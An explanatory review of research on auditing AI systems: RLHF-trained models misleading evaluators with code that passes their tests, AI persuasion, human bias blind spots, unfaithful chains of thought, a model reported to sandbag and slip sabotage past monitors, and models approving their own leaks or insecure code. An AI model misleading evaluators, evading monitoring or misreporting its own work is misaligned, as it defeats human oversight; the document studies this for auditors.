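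It isn't clear which change mattered most. When Chandna and colleagues left the text out again but kept the newer model and new prompts, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model failed to learn correct answers, but the original fall in accuracy also seems to have depended on the older model or its prompts. They showed that training could improve accuracy, but they did not repeat the tests with people, so they did not show how often evaluators would miss the remaining errors.

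Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately chosen the flaws in the reward to study what happens when supervision is poor, and that they never prompted the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. They said that shortening inputs is common in widely used training software, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They also said that withholding the passage from the reward model simulated raters who have no time to check a long source. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

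The reply makes a fair point about intention, but it does not show that the training was typical. A rater who skims a passage for three minutes still sees some of it, whereas the reward model saw none of it. The paper also didn't mention these restrictions, so readers could not take them into account.

The human results still describe these particular models. Evaluators did miss more faults in their outputs, even though they had the passage or could run the code. But the experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or that the effect is usually so large. The programming result is better supported than the question-answering results. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code had shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which could have encouraged dense code. They said they would be somewhat surprised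 if this explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the experiment.

Programming is also the task closest to an audit. Evaluators often relied on a handful of tests they had written. Before RLHF, an incorrect program typically failed the first of these tests, but afterwards incorrect programs could pass them all. One program that did so passed only 27% of the benchmark's full set of tests, while the pre-RLHF model's attempt at the same problem passed 58% and was easier to recognize as incorrect. Programs written after RLHF were also harder to read, which gave evaluators more reason to depend on their own tests.

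Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at recognising flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. That model's internal activity may still have held signs of error. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* interprets such a result as a detector failing to carry over from one task to another. Even so, an auditor should not assume that a detector that works on deliberately trained deception will also work on accidental deception.

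The concern that rewarding approval can make models misleading rests on more than one experiment, and Chandna and colleagues accept it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes earlier research showing that human raters tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On one of the paper's benchmarks, it also substantially increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and statements that are true but leave a false impression.

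### Persuasion in conversation

The evaluators in these experiments judged finished outputs, but an auditor who can question a system also gives it a chance to answer her doubts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive AI systems and skilled people are in such exchanges. The researchers ran four preregistered experiments (they published their plans before collecting data), with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded.

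In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy position, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner, either a person or one of several leading AI models, tried to persuade them, and nobody told them which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

The crowd workers, professional canvassers and competitive debaters who served as human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since they were competing for a top prize of £1,000. The crowd workers had done best in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 contestants. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the issues and did an average of eight hours of paid research.

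| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching and spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was reliably higher than the AI's average.

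The AI's advantage came from supplying a lot of information quickly. It wrote 294 words per reply and responded in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, it changed people's minds only as much as the coached debaters did (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7). Limiting length and speed therefore reduces this kind of influence but doesn't remove it.

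The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely tracked how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims tracked it less well. This part of the evidence is only a correlation between group averages, and the researchers cannot say why more claims persuade. Each claim might persuade a little, or a long list might make a case look strong.

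Participants were poor at noticing false claims. A persuader's share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. They were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

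### From opinions to audit verdicts

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that misaligned AI systems could use persuasion to influence their auditors, but they did not test this. Policy positions have no correct answer that a researcher can look up, so a change of political opinion is not in itself a mistake. Someone whose opinion shifts 13 points after hearing good arguments may have reasoned well. A donation shows that the effect reaches beyond questionnaires, but giving a few pence to a charity is not right or wrong in the way a verdict on code is.

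Participants also had little evidence to check what they heard against. They were not experts, and nobody had asked them to look for faults. An auditor can stop the conversation and run the program, and if it deletes the wrong files, fluent claims should not change her verdict. Chen and colleagues found something similar in AI auditors, which missed almost no faults while the evidence against an item stayed in view, however elaborate the accompanying account. But when the options had no labels, the auditors cited trouble matching evidence to the option it described in about 60% of their false alarms, so the evidence has to be clearly organised as well as available.

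Training might help an auditor resist persuasion, but the study gives only weak evidence of how much. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about an issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Because these figures compare AI with human persuaders, they don't show how far AI would move a real expert. The puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues provide evidence that AI can argue people out of a correct answer.

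The finding about quantity may carry over best, because checking takes time whoever does it. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds. If an auditor needed two minutes to check each claim, checking them all would take 74 minutes, and she would probably check a few and let the rest pass. Each unchecked claim could still make the system seem a little safer.

If a system's true and false claims are equally persuasive, talking with it has much the same effect on an audit as raising the threshold for judging a system faulty. Suppose such conversations lower an auditor's suspicion of every system by half the difference between her average suspicion of faulty systems and her average suspicion of sound ones. If she previously caught 70% of faulty systems and wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones, she would now catch about 35% and wrongly flag about 1.5%. No experiment has measured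 how large the shift would be for a real auditor, and it would matter little when the evidence is overwhelming.

The effects of persuasion fade with time. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy, the AI's effect in those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations. But an auditor would probably sign her verdict long before a system's influence on her had faded this much.

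## Why an auditor's sense of being unbiased is weak evidence

Before she signs a verdict, an auditor can ask herself whether habit, a fluent explanation or her own interests affected it. She will usually conclude that she judged the system on its merits. But she would probably reach the same conclusion if she hadn't, for the following reasons:

1. Most biases work outside awareness. An auditor who gives a system too much credit doesn't notice herself doing so. She just finds its explanation convincing.
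2. When she looks for the reasons behind her verdict, she finds reasons about the system, such as that the tests passed and the code was tidy.
3. She sincerely believes these reasons, and an auditor whom nothing had swayed would give much the same ones.
4. Biased and unbiased auditors therefore feel fair about equally often, so the feeling does little to tell them apart.

### How much a sincere denial is worth

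Suppose, as an invented example, that a client thinks there is a 50% chance that something other than the evidence swayed the auditor. He asks her, and she honestly says no. Of auditors whom something did sway, 90% would say this, and of the others 95% would. (The remaining 5% worry needlessly.) The client should then update as follows:

odds that she was swayed = odds before × (share of swayed auditors who deny it) ÷ (share of other auditors who deny it)

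When an auditor denies being swayed, the odds that she was swayed fall from 1 to about 0.95, which lowers the probability from 50% to about 49%. Her denial would lower it to 10% only if about one in ten swayed auditors denied being swayed.

An auditor's admission that she was swayed is stronger evidence than her denial. Suppose half of auditors are swayed, 10% of those admit it, and 5% of the others wrongly think they were swayed. An admission then raises the probability that an auditor was swayed from 50% to 67%, while a denial lowers it only to 49%. An auditor should therefore take any suspicion of her own bias seriously, but she shouldn't be much reassured if she finds none.

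The 90% and 95% figures are made up. The real ones depend on how well people can detect influences on their own judgement, which psychologists have studied for decades.

### Mistaken explanations of one's own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed earlier experiments in which researchers knew what had influenced people's judgements and could therefore check their explanations. They also ran several of their own. In one, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it mattered.

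An unpublished study that they describe comes closer to testing the fourth step of the argument, because it compares cases where an influence worked with cases where it didn't. Sixty students guessed how people would behave on average in three experiments, and some first learned what one particular person had done. This example strongly affected the guesses about some experiments but had no effect on the guesses about others. Yet the students said they had relied on it moderately every time. If auditors are like these students, asking an auditor how much a system's own safety score influenced her would reveal very little.

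When people say what influenced their judgment, they may be guessing from what would normally influence someone. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an upsetting scene from a novel, with or without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had added to the effect. Students who had read the scene without the passage predicted almost exactly the same thing. The answers of those who had read it therefore gave no sign that they had special knowledge of their own reactions.

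People can also get cause and effect backwards. In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and was warm in one version and cold in the other. Students who saw the cold version disliked his accent more, but they said that his accent had made them dislike him. An auditor who has come to like a helpful system might likewise think that its clear reasoning won her over, when liking it made the reasoning seem clear.

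Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report the reasons for their judgments accurately when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. An auditor who rejects a program because it deleted her files can presumably say so correctly. An auditor who is lenient because she read the favourable test results first is less likely to realise that this is why.

They also admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, which could make such mistakes look more common than they are. But their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports, so they did not succeed in picking situations that favoured mistakes. Other psychologists dispute their broader conclusion and argue that people do have access to some of the causes of their judgements. The argument about auditors depends only on the narrower claim that people often miss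 influences that are subtle or seem irrelevant.

People will even defend choices they never made. In an experiment published in 2005 on what they called choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually explained the choice, sometimes by pointing to details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected.

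The experiment's choice between strangers' faces matters little to most people, and few would suspect a trick. An auditor would surely notice if someone changed her "fail" to a "pass". But she makes dozens of small judgements before reaching a verdict, such as whether an odd reply counts as evasive, and may remember few of them. The experiment suggests that she could fluently explain any one of them without remembering how she made it.

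### Why people trust the feeling anyway

Many people know that bias often goes unnoticed but still trust their own impression that they are free of it. Psychologists call the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others the bias blind spot. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross described eight common biases to 24 Stanford students without calling them biases. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students' mean rating was 5.31 for their own susceptibility and 6.75 for the average American's. A second group of students also rated themselves as less biased than their classmates, and travellers at San Francisco airport rated themselves as less biased than other travellers.

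In a later part of the study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves as better than average. The researchers then explained that most people overrate themselves in this way, and asked how an objective measure would compare with the students' own ratings. Only 19 of the 79 said it would be less flattering.

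Some of the other 60 were probably right, since many people really are better than average. But 60 is about two-thirds of the whole group, and so many were unlikely to be better than average unless the group was unusually virtuous. Learning about the bias had not enabled them to see it in themselves.

Emily Pronin attributes the blind spot largely to what she calls the introspection illusion. When people look into their own minds to learn why they believe or do something, this illusion leads them to give too much weight to what they find, including the absence of any sign of bias. They can't look into anyone else's mind, so they judge other people by their behavior.

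Pronin describes several tests of this idea in her chapter of Zanna's *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology* (2009). In one, which she ran with Kugler in 2007, participants took a supposed test of social intelligence, learned that they had done badly, and then thought aloud about whether the test was any good. Only 3 of the 27 participants showed any awareness that their score might be biasing them. In a parallel study of people rating their own traits, 1 of 32 did. Across both studies, 93% of participants gave no sign of suspecting bias, which is close to the invented 90% above, although some of them may not have been biased.

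Observers saw more bias in these participants than the participants saw in themselves. The more harshly a participant judged the test, the more biased observers thought she was (a correlation of 0.48). Participants' ratings of their own bias had no reliable relation to their harshness (0.17). Hearing a recording of the participant's thoughts made no difference to the observers' ratings, even though most observers believed the recordings were genuine. The observers could still have been wrong, since a person who fails a bad test can correctly call it bad, but they were at least using information that differed between participants.

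Another experiment showed people relying on introspection to judge their own bias. Students at a selective American university read about a plan to take 20% off the admissions score of applicants from the northeastern states. The researchers expected the plan to irritate students from that region, who might take their irritation as a sign of bias. Everyone read the plan on purple paper, and the experimenter told some students that the colour had been annoying people. Northeastern students who heard this rated themselves as less biased than those who did not, apparently because they blamed their irritation on the paper. An auditor who feels uneasy about failing an important client could similarly blame the unease on a long day.

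In one of Pronin and Kugler's experiments, students read a short article about the limits of introspection and afterwards no longer rated themselves as less biased than their classmates. This suggests that auditors can learn to put less trust in their sense of being unbiased. But the students rated only how biased they thought they were, so the result doesn't show that reading the article made their judgements fairer.

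### Admitting to bias in general

An auditor might agree that she has biases, like everyone else, and still be sure that none affected her latest verdict. Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross tested this pattern with 99 Cornell students in *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*. Some students predicted how likely they were to experience good and bad events, such as getting an attractive job or developing lung cancer, and then judged how far wishful thinking had affected their predictions. Others judged the effect of wishful thinking on predictions they might make, or on another student's predictions.

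Students saw the least bias in predictions they had just made, though they more readily admitted that wishful thinking might affect such predictions in general. When they assessed another student's predictions, they saw more bias the further these were from what a typical student would say (a correlation of 0.45). When they assessed their own, there was almost no correlation (−0.01). A general declaration of possible bias at the front of an audit report is therefore weak evidence that the auditor checked a particular verdict for bias.

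Intelligence does not seem to protect people much from the blind spot. *Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) asked 661 American adults to rate themselves and the average American on 14 biases. On a seven-point scale, they rated themselves 1.48 points less biased on average, and about 85% showed a blind spot that was at least marginally significant. Only one person's score was *significantly* in the opposite direction, so others may have rated themselves slightly more biased than average. The university's press release, *Researchers Find Everyone Has a Bias Blind Spot* (Rea, 2015), leaves out this qualification and reports that only one adult in 661 said they were more biased than average.

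The published correlations between the blind spot and measures of ability and thinking style are small and mixed, although the press release also states that the blind spot is unrelated to intelligence. People with higher mathematics scores on a college entrance exam had slightly smaller blind spots (−0.13), as did people who did better on puzzles with tempting wrong answers (−0.23). People who enjoyed thinking hard had slightly larger ones (0.16). These correlations are too weak for a client to assume that a clever auditor will recognise her own biases.

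People with larger blind spots also paid less attention to advice and gained less from training meant to reduce another bias. An auditor who is sure she is fair may therefore resist the help she needs.

### Is the blind spot partly an artefact?

Researchers usually tell participants that people in general show a bias, then ask each participant to rate how strongly she and the average person show it. A participant who gives the average person a high rating may only be repeating what the researchers said. She has no similar reason to give herself a high rating, because "most people do this" doesn't imply that she does.

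*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation in two experiments with 1,057 people. The blind spot appeared again in both. But ratings of other people clustered on the high side of the scale, while self-ratings varied more, as expected if the instructions had mainly affected ratings of others. Mandel and colleagues also note that students in the 2002 surveys rated a parent as no more biased than themselves. People may see extra bias in an anonymous average person but not in individuals they know well.

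Their results also gave less support to the introspection illusion. Participants said they relied more on how people generally behave than on introspection, even when judging themselves. Differences in reliance on introspection explained only about 1% of the variation in the blind spot. This evidence isn't decisive, because it depends on people's reports of how they reached their ratings, which may also be unreliable.

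So it's uncertain how much more bias people see in others than in themselves outside these surveys. But the argument about auditors doesn't depend on that difference. If biased and unbiased auditors would both deny being biased, an auditor's denial is weak evidence, even if she is no better at spotting bias in her colleagues than in herself.

In Mandel and colleagues' second experiment, 404 people rated their susceptibility to six biases and did a task that measured each of them. For five of the six biases, people who claimed to be less biased than others were not detectably less biased on the task. The exception was the halo effect, in which one good quality makes a person's other qualities look better.

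Mandel and colleagues cite surveys in which forensic experts saw bias as a problem among other forensic experts but saw much less of it in their own judgements. Those surveys may have the same problem with wording, but they suggest that professional training doesn't remove the pattern.

### Misjudging the effects of AI

People can also be wrong about how AI affects their work. In 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI tools. Beforehand, the developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the tools had cut it by 20%. They had actually taken 19% longer when they could use AI.

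The developers were wrong even about the direction of the effect, and they were still wrong after doing the work. The trial was small and measured speed rather than quality of judgement. But an auditor who feels that an AI assistant made her review more thorough is relying on a similar impression, and thoroughness is harder to measure than time.

AI tools have improved a great deal since early 2025. In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up and thought AI was likely making developers faster by then. But it considered its new measurements unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and some held back tasks they might have had to do without it. Developers who feel faster today may well be right, but they also felt faster in 2025, when AI was slowing them down, so the feeling alone can't establish that AI now speeds them up.

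AI can also change people's opinions without their noticing. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write about social issues with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Across two experiments with more than 2,500 people, the writers' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Most did not realise that the suggestions were slanted or had influenced them. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't reduce the effect.

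The participants in these experiments weren't auditing, and attitudes to social issues are probably easier to change than a verdict on code that crashes. But many auditors now draft their findings with AI assistance. If the assistant suggests "minor concern" where the auditor might have written "serious concern", she may accept the wording and come to see the problem as minor.

### When confidence is a useful guide

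One objection is that people's confidence is often informative. A chess master who feels sure that a move is good is usually right. An experienced programmer who senses a problem in some code often has a good reason, even if she can't yet say what it is. So it seems odd to dismiss an auditor's confidence in her verdict.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed that it deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable clues and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. They thought a person may feel just as confident when these conditions are missing, with much less reason to be.

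Some parts of an audit offer both reliable clues and feedback on the auditor's judgments. A reviewer who predicts whether programs will pass their tests learns the answer within minutes, and after hundreds of programs her confidence should be some evidence of her accuracy. An auditor judging whether a model is hiding its aims has neither, because nobody knows which clues are reliable and she may never find out whether she was right. In the puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues, people adjusted their reliance on a bad adviser only when feedback exposed its errors.

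The surveys by Pronin and colleagues fit this account. Students did not rate themselves as better than their classmates at avoiding procrastination, fear of public speaking, or the planning fallacy (the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take). People notice the first two as they happen and the third when they miss a deadline. They are more realistic about failings they get to see, but realism doesn't necessarily cure the failing. The researchers remark that noticing their own missed deadlines hadn't stopped them from missing more.

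Confidence can also become less reliable when the material changes. Suppose an auditor has learned from years of feedback that when she feels 90% sure of a judgment about human-written code, she is right about 90% of the time. She then starts reviewing code from a model trained on human approval, whose bad code may have the features she associates with good code. If it does, she will feel as sure as before but be right less often, and she won't be able to detect the drop in accuracy from her confidence alone.

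An auditor can still use differences in her confidence to decide where to look again. If she is 95% sure about most items but only 60% sure about a few, those few are a sensible place to spend extra time. But she can't treat the 95% as proof that the other items need no further check.

### Choosing a safeguard with a judgement one distrusts

Another objection is that the argument undermines itself. An auditor who can't trust her own judgement must still use it to choose a safeguard, and a bias towards passing the system could lead her to choose a weak one. If she uses a second safeguard to check the first, she has to rely on the same judgement to choose that one, and so on without end.

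An auditor's sense of being unbiased is weak evidence that she is, but that doesn't make all her judgements worthless. She can still use them to check for bias, just as someone who suspects that her kitchen scale is wrong can test it with a one-kilogram weight. That person relies on her judgement to choose the weight and read the dial, but not on her feeling that the scale seemed accurate yesterday.

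An auditor can limit the effect of her bias by fixing the rules in advance. Suppose she decides, before seeing any results, that a chatbot fails if it gives dangerous instructions in more than 2 of 200 test conversations, and it then does so in 3. She may sincerely think the third reply is too vague to count, but under the rule she has to either fail the chatbot or record an exception that others can question. She also couldn't have adjusted the limit to fit the result, because she set it before she knew the result.

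The rule still requires someone to judge whether each reply is dangerous, and an auditor who wants the system to pass can judge all 200 replies leniently. She could also have set a generous limit if she already knew that her client needed a pass. Fixed rules are more useful against biases that arise during the audit, such as being won over by the system's explanations, than against an interest that she had from the start.

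An outside party with no stake in the result can help with the second problem by setting the limit, or by classifying replies without knowing which verdict they favour. The auditor may need to choose this person, and her bias could affect the choice. But it is harder to pick someone whose errors will favour her preferred verdict than to reinterpret one awkward reply. Someone else, such as a regulator, could also choose. The outsider may still have been trained in the same way as the auditor, read the same misleading evidence and make the same mistakes.

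Of the ways to check an audit, looking at later outcomes depends least on the auditor's impression of her own fairness. If a system she passed later leaks customer data through a security hole she examined, the leak is evidence against her verdict, however sure she felt. But outcomes can take a long time to appear, and many faults are never discovered. Someone also has to judge whether the audit should have caught the fault, and the auditor is poorly placed to do that. Clients can get answers sooner by measuring how many known faults an auditor finds, which doesn't require her to know whether she is biased.

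## Why a system's account of itself is weak evidence

An auditor learns very little by asking a system whether it is honest, whether it has the aims its developer intended, or whether it has finished the job. An honest system and a deceptive one will both answer yes. A system trained on human approval may also answer yes because raters liked that answer, whether or not it has any information on the matter.

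As with auditors, an admission is stronger evidence than a denial, because neither a deceptive coding agent nor an eager-to-please one would normally volunteer that it had skipped the tests. An admission still needs checking, because models sometimes report things about themselves that never happened.

### Access, cause and motive

Suppose the agent reports instead that it ran all the tests and they passed. Whether she should believe this depends on three separate questions:

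- **Access:** does the system have the information it is reporting? If the agent ran the tests hours ago and the results have since dropped out of the text it can read, it may have nothing to go on.
- **Cause:** does the report come from that information? The agent may have the results in front of it and still write "all tests passed" because messages about finished work usually end that way. If so, it would have written the same thing had the tests failed.
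- **Motive:** is the system disposed to report truthfully? If training gave higher scores to reports of success, it may not be.

A system can describe itself correctly without having examined its own workings. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the design behind most current language models, because it learned the phrase in training. Lindsey also doesn't count a report as introspection if the model could have worked it out by rereading its own earlier output. An auditor has a practical reason to exclude such reports too, since she can read that output herself.

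### Noticing an inserted concept

To test access and cause, a researcher needs to know what is going on inside the model. In 2025, Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, ensured this by inserting a known concept into a Claude model's internal activity. He recorded the model's activity as it responded to "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern that represented the concept. He told the model that he might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything.

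A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time with the most favourable settings. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to have noticed one.

The pattern did not make the model more inclined to answer yes to unrelated yes-or-no questions, so a general bias toward yes does not explain these reports, and some of them did depend on the model's internal state. They are still a poor basis for reassurance. If half of all trials contained an injection and the model missed 80% of the injections, an answer of "no" would lower the chance of an injection only from 50% to 44%. In one miss, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

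The 20% figure also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42% of 50 trials with an injection and in 20% of trials without one. Only two of the 50 replies showed any sign of the injected concept. An auditor looking for an unknown fault is closer to this situation, because she can't describe the fault in her question.

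Training also affected the reports. Some model versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests often claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none. Opus 4.1 is now several generations old, and newer models may do better. But among the other models in the study, more capable ones did not reliably score higher.

### What a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) suggests why models can report some internal states and not others. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to write a particular word later, and called the collection of these patterns the J-space. They averaged over a thousand prompts to find what the model could talk about in general, not just what it was about to write.

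In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the model's internal pattern for soccer was active. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

They then split each of the model's concept representations into the part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of the total, and the part outside it. When they replaced the small part with the corresponding part of another concept's representation, the new concept became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. An equally strong swap of the larger part did this in only 5%. The model's reports therefore drew almost entirely on a small part of what it represented.

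Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes how a model's report can fail to match its behaviour. Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French, but continued it in fluent Spanish when asked. Its answer about the language was wrong even though the information that guided its writing was intact.

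The researchers caused this split artificially, and the experiment doesn't show how often such splits occur by themselves. Their method is also approximate, since it mainly finds concepts the model can express in a single token. But the experiment gives an auditor a reason to doubt even a well-meant explanation, because the model may be unable to describe the process that produced a fault.

### Do models mention what changed their answers?

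A model writes its chain of thought while working on the task, so it might seem more trustworthy than the model's answer to a question about itself. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. They usually can't observe what led to the answer directly, so they plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave models multiple-choice exam questions with and without a cue, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours option D. They kept the cases where the cue made a model switch to the suggested answer, which was usually wrong. Another model then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the cue's influence, and repeating the cue was not enough to count. The table compares three reasoning models, which developers train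 to work through problems at length, with the best of the ordinary models.

| Cue that changed the answer | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for the option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted into the model's earlier reply | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
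| The user asks "Are you sure?" | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |

The reasoning models did much better, but the last row shows a problem for an auditor who questions a system. If she expresses doubt about an answer and the model changes it, the new reasoning will almost never mention that her doubt caused the change, so she may mistake that reasoning for independent support.

Chua and Evans suspect that training on approval is part of the cause. When they had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, it preferred those that left out the cue's influence to those that mentioned it. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to the reward models that developers use.

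Later results vary widely between models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced an answer, the model acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A simple keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers, so an auditor who sees only the answers will miss most of them.

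Anthropic reported that hint-based tests had stopped being informative for some of its recent models, because the models seldom used the hints any more. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes this. It describes a replication done with an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which all thirty models tested still followed some hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and they rarely mentioned the hints.

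That replication has weaknesses of its own. Many of the newer models show users only a summary of their reasoning, which might leave out a hint that the full text mentions. The results also depended heavily on which model was the judge. Claude 3 Opus found much less acknowledgement than Claude Opus 4.8 in the same transcripts, and nobody had established which was right. The researcher was about 85% confident that all the basic conclusions were accurate.

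Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on unmodified standard test questions too. It found less of this in reasoning models.

### The case for reading the reasoning anyway

A chain of thought can leave out a hint and still be useful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports that models mentioned hints far more often when they had more room to write, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Even a hint that the model never mentioned could affect the answer through the written reasoning.

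METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) proposes treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps the model remember and plan, and asking only whether it holds enough information to monitor the model in practice. METR's experiments suggested that it might. A model can follow a hint to a multiple-choice answer without writing anything down, but it may need the scratchpad to carry out long and complicated sabotage. In that case, the plan will probably appear in the chain of thought.

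This argument depends on models continuing to need the scratchpad and not learning to control what they write in it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, reported that Astra could control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

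OpenAI adds that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. But its standard evaluations also showed the decline, according to the model's system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

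Future designs could leave auditors even less reasoning to read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a design with which a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it out. The safety experts it interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could read none of a model's reasoning.

### Models judging their own actions

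So far the reports have concerned hidden states, but models can also misjudge actions they can see. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate the safety or correctness of actions such as changing code and forwarding emails. The researchers kept the action the same and varied where it appeared. The user either presented it in a fresh conversation or asked for a rating after it appeared as something the model had just done.

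Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one test, researchers hid instructions in a code repository that led models to write insecure code. The models were then five times as likely to approve that code when it appeared as their own earlier work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 out of 10 when it had leaked them itself. Such large reversals were uncommon, but five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction.

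The models also became worse at telling working code from faulty code. Their AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen working program above a randomly chosen faulty one, was 0.99 in the baseline format, 0.92 when the model rated code from its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply. Guessing would score 0.5. Ratings rose most for the faulty programs.

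Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias came from the layout of the conversation and was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently reduce it. In terms of the three questions, the models had access to everything they needed, but something other than the quality of the action influenced their reports, and nothing suggests that they were trying to protect themselves.

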